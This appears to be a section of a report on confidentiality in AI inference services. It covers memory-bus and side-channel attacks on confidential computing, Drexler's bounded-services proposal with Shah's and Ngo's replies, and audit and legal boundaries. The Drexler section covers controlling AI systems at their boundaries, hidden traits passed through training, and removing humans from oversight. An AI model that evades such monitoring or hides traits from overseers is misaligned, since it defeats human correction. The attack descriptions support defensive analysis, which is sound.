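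The chip makers did not dispute the results. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. It told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. AMD also said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its technology is not meant to stop such attacks, and that it had no plans for a fix. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory.

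The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a newer attack, DDRop, which needs an interposer that costs under $200. The attacker must control the server's software and have brief access to the machine. The interposer makes the memory silently ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data. That data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers used this to read a protected machine's memory and to replace the measurement it reports to clients.

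Intel's and AMD's position is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company and trusts its physical security. It is much less reassuring when a small provider owns the machines and tells customers they don't have to trust it. After TEE.fail, Phala told customers they remained "fully protected" because its machines were in professionally managed data centres with cameras and access controls. It also conceded that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. Some companies are therefore adding proof of location or lists of individual processors known to be in secure buildings.

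SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related weakness that an attacker can exploit without a circuit board on the client's intended server. The attacker redirects the client's connection so that the client checks a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. The researchers, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

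### Signals that memory encryption does not hide

A protected machine still has to send its answer over a network. If it streams tokens one at a time, the operator can record the size and timing of each message, as any network eavesdropper can. Padding helps only if the machine adds it inside the protected region. Customers who share a prefix cache inside that region can still use response times to learn about each other's prompts, so the software needs separate caches or cache salts. NCC Group found a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' IP addresses in Google's system, though Google considered the risk low because many people use the relay at once.

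The operator can also watch which parts of memory the software uses. Before a model processes a prompt, a *tokenizer* splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table. Encryption hides the contents of the table but not which entries the tokenizer visits. The TDXRay attack uses these look-ups to recover prompts from Intel TDX machines. According to *OTRO* (2026), the attacker first sends their own prompts to learn where each entry is, then follows a victim's look-ups to within 64 bytes. The reconstructed prompts were more than 90 percent similar to the originals.

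This is more worrying than TEE.fail for a customer who distrusts the provider, because the operator needs only software on a machine it already runs. *TDXRay* reports that AMD said such side channels were already known and outside its threat model, and advised developers to write software whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. *OTRO* tests one way to do this for tokenizers. The method, oblivious memory, hides the entry a program needs among other look-ups.

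### Who customers trust instead

Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data. With NEAR AI, the worker would depend less on the operator's staff and more on Intel's and NVIDIA's signing keys, their firmware and whoever approves new software. The firmware is complicated enough to have its own bugs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports some that reviewers found in Intel's code, with working demonstrations of how to exploit them.

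Apple makes the chips, signs the software and operates the service. The public log still limits what Apple can do secretly, because a software version that copied prompts would have to appear in the log before iPhones would use it, and outsiders could later examine it.

### The cost in speed

Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the processor and the GPU. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical requests and almost none for large models with long prompts. Some of the researchers work for Phala, which sells the technology, but Chrapek and colleagues found similar results in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). Throughput on the same kind of GPU fell by 4 to 8 percent, and the drop shrank as batches and prompts grew. At those rates, a provider with 100 busy GPUs would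 need between four and nine more to do the same work.

Confidential computing reduced throughput by up to 10 percent and made replies take up to 20 percent longer for models running on Intel processors without a GPU. Speed is therefore a weak reason not to use it for legal or medical questions. These figures don't include the overhead of padding messages or separating caches, which a provider would also need to do to close the side channels.

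### Abuse monitoring and debugging

A provider that can't read prompts can't use them to catch criminals or find faults. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) describes a similar conflict in messaging, where users expect only the people in a conversation to have access to it. Even so, Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing private inference, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published white papers on it.

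One compromise is to run the abuse classifier inside the protected machine and let only its alerts out. The measurement must then cover both the classifier and the serving software. Otherwise the operator could swap in a classifier that flags any mention of a trade union. Publishing the classifier would let outsiders check it, but would also let attackers practise against it. An independent auditor could instead examine it privately and approve its fingerprint, but the worker would then have to trust the auditor too.

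Alerts are hard to act on without the text of the conversation. If abuse is as rare as questions about money laundering were in the earlier example, most alerts will be false, and a reviewer who can't see the conversations can't tell which. The provider could keep flagged conversations encrypted and require two organisations to agree before anyone opens one. Only flagged conversations would lose some confidentiality, and the rule would be part of software that clients can check.

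For debugging, Apple lets only predefined kinds of logs and measurements leave its machines. Engineers can see from these that requests are failing or slow, but not that the assistant misread a sick note. The legal assistant could instead return an encrypted trace to the worker's phone with each answer. If it got her deadline wrong, she could choose to send the trace to the deployer, whose engineers would see the passages the software had looked up for that one conversation.

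## When a leaking service can still be treated as one unit

Even protected hardware leaks some information, so a deployer cannot buy a service with no leaks. It still has to test the service it uses, sign a contract for it and decide who pays when something goes wrong. Each of these tasks treats the service as a single unit with a boundary, and whether that is reasonable depends on the task. For example, a leak that breaks a promise of secrecy may not affect a test of the service's legal accuracy.

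### Noninterference and leakage limits

The strictest standard is noninterference, which means that nothing one customer does changes what another observes. Probably no commercial service that shares machines between customers meets it, because the wording of an answer can depend on the other requests in its batch. The legal assistant could come close if it ran on its own machine in fixed time slots, served one person per slot and wiped its memory between slots, but few people would pay for that.

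The standard is more useful for single mechanisms. If every user has a separate cache salt, an engineer can check that one user's text never speeds up another user's prompt, whatever either of them types. That guarantee covers only the cache, and the two users may still wait in the same queue.

A weaker standard allows leakage up to a stated limit. A contract might promise that nobody on the network can learn more than 1 bit about which of sixteen equally common kinds of case a worker has. That would at most double an observer's chance of guessing the kind of case, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8. An auditor can test such a promise only if it names the observer, the secret and the period. If the limit applies to each conversation, four conversations about the same dispute could reveal all 4 bits needed to identify the kind of case, so the period should be at least as long as the dispute.

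A limit of this kind doesn't handle stolen logs well. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a thief copies the deployer's whole database, which would reveal all 4 bits about every user at once. The average leakage is still only 0.004 bits per person per year, far below the limit. A sensible contract therefore needs one number for steady leakage and another for the chance of total exposure. Engineers can estimate steady leakage by measuring traffic. The chance of a theft is much harder to estimate, and the three providers that Dragos caught leaking planted secrets hadn't known about their own breaches.

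### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, wanted to know when somebody can predict what one part of a system will do without modelling the rest. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates his answer with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the temperatures within each room are nearly equal, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

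Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the others didn't exist. In the long run, the other rooms matter, but only through their overall temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) showed mathematically that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus a simple system with one variable for each of them.

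The same thing happens with computers that share work. Suppose the legal assistant and a recipe service each run on two servers, and each server has some seconds of work waiting. At every step, the two servers of a service swap 40 percent of their waiting work with each other. Each also swaps 1 percent with the matching server of the other service, because the two services rent from the same cloud. No new work arrives and none is finished. If the assistant's servers hold $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the recipe service's hold $b_1$ and $b_2$, the assistant's first server next holds

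$$a_1'=0.59\,a_1+0.40\,a_2+0.01\,b_1,$$

and the other three follow the same pattern. The last column of the table is a forecast for the assistant that ignores the recipe service completely.

| Step | Legal assistant | Recipe service | Forecast for the assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 and 60 | 40 and 0 | 100 and 60 |
| 1 | 83.4 and 75.4 | 24.6 and 16.6 | 84 and 76 |
| 2 | 79.6 and 78.0 | 22.0 and 20.4 | 80.8 and 79.2 |
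| 5 | 77.1 and 77.1 | 22.9 and 22.9 | 80 and 80 |
| 34 | 65.1 and 65.1 | 34.9 and 34.9 | 80 and 80 |
| 200 | 50.5 and 50.5 | 49.5 and 49.5 | 80 and 80 |

The difference between the assistant's own two servers shrinks to a fifth at each step, from 40 to 8 to 1.6. The gap between the two services' averages shrinks by only 2 percent per step, so it halves after

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.98}\approx 34$$

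steps. The forecast is wrong by 0.6 seconds after one step and by almost 15 after 34. Somebody who can tolerate an error of 5 seconds can ignore the recipe service for nine steps. A test of one service in isolation therefore has a shelf life, which depends on how strong the outside links are and how much error the tester can accept.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of this approximation to the strongest link between groups, how tightly the parts of each group are linked, and how sensitive each group's behaviour is to small disturbances.

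The legal assistant also has fast and slow links. Its database, router and model affect each other within seconds, while users take weeks to learn how it behaves and the provider may retrain the model a few times a year. A test of its legal advice can reasonably leave out users' adaptation for a few weeks, but it has to include the model because every answer depends on it. By Simon's standard, a boundary between the deployer's software and the model cuts through one of the strongest links in the system.

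The philosopher Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, thought Simon was a little too optimistic. He pointed out that the links that cut across a system's parts are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. A link that is usually weak can become strong when something fails, as OpenRouter found when its cache failed and overloaded its database. If the link between the two services in the example rose from 1 to 30 percent for a single step, the gap between them would fall from 60 to 24 in that step instead of the usual 45 or so. Testers who measure links only in ordinary conditions will overestimate how long their results stay valid.

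### Weak links can still carry secrets

Suppose the recipe service wants to keep its workload secret from the legal assistant's engineers. They know that their own servers held 100 and 60 seconds of work, and that the first one held 83.4 a step later. They also know the rates of exchange, so they can calculate

$$b_1=\frac{83.4-0.59\times100-0.40\times60}{0.01}=\frac{0.4}{0.01}=40,$$

which is exactly what the recipe service's first server held. The link was weak enough to leave out of a forecast, yet it revealed the number completely. A 1 percent link makes the signal small, and anyone who can measure precisely enough can multiply it by 100.

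Noise makes this harder, but repeated readings can overcome it, as with other side channels. Even if random noise typically moves each reading by 10 seconds, the engineers could average 1,000 independent readings of the same state and tell an idle server from one with 100 seconds of work about 94 percent of the time.

Simon's essay uses a safe to explain problem solving, but the example also shows how much a small cue can help an attacker. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes $100^{10}$ combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. The click has no noticeable effect on how the safe works. An attacker who recovers a prompt from a shared cache has the same advantage, because he can confirm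 each token before guessing the next.

Strong links don't necessarily leak secrets either. Two providers that rent from the same cloud may always fail together, so it is foolish to plan for each separately, but no one can learn about the worker's illness from their shared outage. Near-decomposability is therefore a reasonable standard for deciding how long a test result holds, or whether one service can replace another without disrupting everything around it, but it is not evidence of confidentiality.

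### Drexler's case for bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argued for thinking of AI as a collection of separate services. He based this on how people develop AI and what they use it for, and objected to the usual picture among researchers of very capable AI as a single agent with its own goals.

Drexler's main example is a translation system, which takes in text, returns text and then stops. It would translate better if it knew a lot about psychology, history and chemistry, and it could know more than any person without having any aim beyond the next translation. He argued that training it hard for quality and efficiency would constrain it further, since effort spent on anything else would be wasted. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the argument in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that produces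 limited results with limited resources in a limited time.

Drexler calls the full idea Comprehensive AI Services. It is comprehensive because developing new services is itself a service. When a customer needs a service that doesn't exist yet, other systems can design, train and test it. The whole collection can then do any task, although no single system can. AI research could also speed up this way, as tools build better tools, without any system rewriting itself.

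The safety case is based on a practice in software engineering, where programmers describe a component by what it does, hide how it works and combine it with others. Drexler thought a stable product built for one purpose was well suited to long testing before release. Developers could also pool what many copies had learned, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. Competing services could check one another's work.

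He also saw ways to control a system at its boundary without understanding what happens inside it. A system can't perform a task that needs information it doesn't have, and it can't pass on information it never received, even in a private code. Because digital memory is a separate component, an operator can let a system do a job without letting it learn from the job. A supervisor could also monitor which other services a system calls, and investigate if a food-production system consulted a service for making neurotoxins.

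Drexler didn't think this made AI safe. He expected services to help people with bad intentions and to make dangerous agents easier to build, and he acknowledged that some combinations of stable components could behave unexpectedly.

### Replies from Shah and Ngo

Shah agreed that collections of services would probably come before any single general agent, but he doubted they would stay ahead. In image recognition and language, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from designed parts. He expected them to overtake collections of services too, once developers had enough computing power and data. He also thought Drexler had not dealt with systems that keep learning or planning while people use them. Testing before release can't cover what such a system learns afterwards.

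Drexler answered in emails that Shah later published in part. He thought that single agents seem simpler and more flexible only because people treat all their machinery as an opaque box. Shah still disagreed on this point, but he thought it reasonable to expect even integrated systems to specialise in limited tasks and not search broadly for long-term plans.

A commenter on Shah's post suggested a middle case, in which several services, such as a translator and a keyboard's autocorrect, rely on one shared language service and send their errors back to improve it. Shah replied that the shared part would become more specialised to its users and harder for people to interpret. The services would still look separate to a customer even though they were connected through training.

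Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He doubted that complex work divides neatly. While writing his reply, he had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how a service for understanding the ideas would pass that impression to a separate service for writing.

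Somebody also has to choose and combine the services. Ngo argued that an overseer able to do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over long periods, so it might closely resemble the agent Drexler wanted to avoid. Companies would have good reasons to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice, the company may eventually connect the advice directly to the systems that carry it out and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

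Shah's technical prediction has held up better than Drexler's picture of many specialised systems, since one general model can now translate, write software and advise on employment law. Drexler was closer to right about the business, because companies sell the same model as many separate products, each with its own instructions and limits. They also sell agents that work for hours and call other services, so these agents have much looser limits on time and resources than a translation system.

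### Which of Drexler's arguments need a closed boundary

His argument about missing information depends heavily on a closed boundary. A system can't use what it doesn't have, but to rely on that, an operator has to know everything that gets in. The legal assistant receives passages it looks up, earlier turns of the conversation and results from outside tools, and a capable model can infer more from these than anyone meant to provide. Training can also pass on hidden traits, as the experiments with lists of numbers showed. Shah's summary mentions inferring what a service could know from its inputs, but that inference is only as reliable as the list of inputs.

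Monitoring which services a system calls has a similar weakness, because a supervisor can see that the assistant called a provider but not that the provider forwarded the request to a reseller. Work stays separate from learning only if nobody later trains on the logs.

The argument for testing before release does not require secrecy. A test of an answer is still correct if an eavesdropper learns the answer's length, but it becomes wrong if the supplier changes the model under the same name or if users gradually learn what to type to get the result they want. For this purpose, the right condition is near-decomposability, together with a set date for repeating the test.

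Other parts of the case would hold however much the services leaked. If a stranger reads the logs of a translation system with broad knowledge, the system doesn't acquire broad aims. Automated research, division of labour and competition between services are also possible when components leak.

Pooled learning needs an open boundary because the developer has to collect data from systems in use. This data flow makes self-driving cars safer, but in the legal assistant it would send the worker's conversation back to the provider. Drexler's model therefore requires boundaries that are tight enough for control and open enough for learning, which is hard to achieve without deciding in detail which information may cross. Methods that report only broad patterns from conversations could reduce this conflict, though developers would learn somewhat less.

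### How auditors and laws draw the line

American government agencies must approve an information system before using it, so they need a rule for where a system ends. NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *system boundary* to include every component that one official authorises and exclude connected systems that have their own authorisation. Under NIST's guidance, as quoted by Rise8, organisations have flexibility in choosing the boundary, but the components generally have the same direct management.

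Defining a unit by who manages it is convenient because a manager can order changes. But management boundaries don't match how strongly the parts are linked or where information flows. The legal assistant and its model have different managers, although the worker needs both to get an answer.

FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for federal use, has moved away from this approach. Its older *Authorization Boundary Guidance* treated an external service as used by a system but not part of it, and required companies to disclose it. In 2025, *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* proposed replacing the boundary with a simpler test. The *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) then covered everything likely to handle federal information or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

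The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), took effect in June. For each relevant third-party resource, a company must document why it needs the resource, how it uses and configures it, and what it has done to limit possible harm to federal data. Since November, FedRAMP has listed these resources on its public product pages.

A test based on the flow of information suits AI services much better than one based on management. If the legal assistant handled federal data, its deployer would have to account for the router, the provider and the monitoring company. But the 2025 version of the test covers only how a company uses and configures an outside resource, and doesn't include an inspection of the resource itself. It also lets the company determine its own scope, and the company can't document a reseller it doesn't know about.

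Private customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and sometimes over confidentiality or privacy. The report can treat the company's suppliers in two ways. Under the *carve-out method*, it describes what a supplier does and which controls the company assumes the supplier has, but the accountants don't test those controls. Under the *inclusive method*, the accountants also examine the supplier's relevant controls, which requires the supplier's cooperation.

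Carve-outs are cheaper and more common, but the customer must collect a separate report from each supplier and check that it covers the assumed controls. If the router carves out the provider and the provider carves out its cloud host, the deployer needs three reports, which may cover different months. The router's report could be clean and accurate but contain no evidence about the provider, which reads the prompts.

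The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, distinguishes controllers from processors by who decides the purpose of the processing. A provider that acts as the deployer's processor becomes a controller if it decides to use the worker's question for its own purpose, such as training. The same company can therefore handle the same text on the same machine, first on the deployer's behalf and then on its own. A boundary based on purpose is more precise than one around a building or a company, but outsiders can't see purposes, so they depend on what the provider discloses.

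The EU AI Act assigns duties mainly according to who puts a product on the market. Under the Act, a *provider* develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system professionally. The company that sells the legal assistant is therefore a provider under the Act, although the industry would call it a deployer. The developer of the underlying model is the provider of a general-purpose model. A trade union whose staff use the assistant is a deployer, while the worker, who uses it privately, is neither.

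Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, except some open ones, to tell companies that build on them what the models can and cannot do. This helps the assistant's seller test its product. But a monitoring company that only stores debugging traces has no obvious role under the Act, however much of the worker's conversation it holds. The GDPR covers that company as a processor, so both laws are needed to cover the whole service.

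### Auditing the whole company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole of each company that develops the most capable models. They describe four ways that a correct audit of one system can still mislead people about the company.

An auditor may examine a company's best-known product but not an internal tool with wider permissions. The company may change a filter, a prompt or the routing between models after the audit, so the results no longer describe the system in use. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public interface well but leave its training systems or internal storage exposed. The theft of Together AI's test samples followed a similar pattern.

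Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit could have found. Limited assurance takes a few weeks and relies mostly on access to one system and the company's own statements. Moderate assurance takes months and adds internal documents, samples of logs and interviews with staff. High assurance involves several years of oversight, with full access to the models and authority to investigate anything. At the highest level, auditors assume the company may be trying to deceive them, so they make unannounced inspections and take hardware apart to look for tampering.

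They recommend limited assurance as a baseline for all frontier model developers, and moderate assurance soon for the leading ones. In January they thought the two higher levels might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. Several work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI and could gain business from such a system, but the four errors they describe are real regardless.

The low levels offer little to a customer worried about leaks. An auditor who spends three weeks sending prompts to a model won't notice a thief copying requests at the edge of the network, or a gap between the retention policy and what engineers actually store. Even a thorough audit of the provider would cover the model behind the legal assistant but not the deployer's database or the router.

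### Three boundaries for the legal assistant

The narrowest boundary for the legal assistant contains only the model, meaning the weights and the program that runs them. The next contains the application, which is everything the deployer runs or can configure, including its settings with suppliers. The widest contains every company that handles a request. In the table, "partly" means somebody responsible for what's inside the boundary can limit the leak but can't examine or close all of it.

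| Leak | Model only | Application | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that recite training text | Inside | Partly: the deployer can test answers but can't see the training data | Inside |
| Conversations in the deployer's database | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Traces at the monitoring company | Outside | Partly: the deployer chooses what to send and how long to keep it | Inside |
| The provider's abuse-monitoring log | Outside | Partly: the deployer can ask for zero data retention | Inside |
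| Size and timing of messages to the worker's phone | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Cache shared with other users | Outside | Partly: the deployer can set a salt if the provider offers one | Inside |
| Requests forwarded to an undisclosed reseller | Outside | Outside | Inside, once somebody discovers the reseller |
| Users who work out a secret threshold | Outside | Partly: the deployer can publish or change it | Partly: users still compare results |
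| History on the worker's phone that a court demands | Outside | Partly: the deployer can let the app delete it | Partly: the worker and the court stay outside |

The boundary around the model leaves out nearly everything that could hurt the worker. Researchers can still use it to compare models, and deployers can use it to choose between them, provided nobody presents the result as evidence about the finished service.

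The application is the best unit for testing legal advice. The deployer can run the whole product with its real prompts and document searches, and can repeat the test when a supplier changes something. Treating the application as the unit also makes the deployer responsible for several leaks it can easily fix, such as unpadded messages. But it doesn't let the deployer verify what happens to a prompt after the application sends it to the router.

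A claim about confidentiality has to cover the whole chain of companies, because one company that keeps a copy can defeat the precautions of all the others. Even then, the chain's boundary is incomplete where nobody knows who belongs inside it, as on the routes that Dragos couldn't fully trace.

### What a wide boundary costs

Examining the whole chain requires access to companies that may compete with each other and have no contract with the deployer. It also creates a new risk, because an auditor who reads samples of logs becomes one more person who can see the worker's question. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality, or using AI to summarise what the auditors can't see directly. For most checks on retention, auditors could plant their own requests instead of reading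 customers' conversations.

Auditing the whole chain would cost far too much for one small deployer. Suppose a proper audit costs $100,000 per company and the chain has six companies. A deployer with 2,000 customers would have to charge each of them $300 for a single round of audits. But the provider serves many other deployers, and if 5,000 of them share the cost of auditing it, each pays only $20.

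It therefore makes sense to audit each company once and let all its customers rely on the result. This brings back the main weakness of carve-outs, because problems often occur where two companies' systems connect, for example when one fails to pass on a privacy setting, so somebody has to test those connections. The deployer can do some of this testing by sending requests with canaries through the whole route. This costs much less than an audit and doesn't require the suppliers' permission, although some contracts may restrict it.

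A wide boundary can also make responsibility less clear. If six companies form one unit, each can blame another, and the worker cannot find out which is right. A boundary around the application gives her one company to complain to, but that company may reply that the leak happened elsewhere.

Inspection and liability can have different boundaries. Auditors can follow the worker's words through the whole chain while the deployer remains liable to her for all of it and recovers its losses from whichever supplier was at fault. The GDPR already has a similar rule for cases where several companies are responsible for harm from the same use of personal data. Each is liable to the injured person for the full amount, and a company that pays it can claim the others' shares from them.

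This is fairer to the worker than asking her to identify the leak, and it gives the deployer a strong reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But it is hard on a small deployer, which might owe far more than it ever earned from the assistant and have to sue a much larger provider to recover the money. If the deployer goes bankrupt first, the worker may get nothing from it, so a promise to answer for the whole chain is worth much more when insurance backs it.
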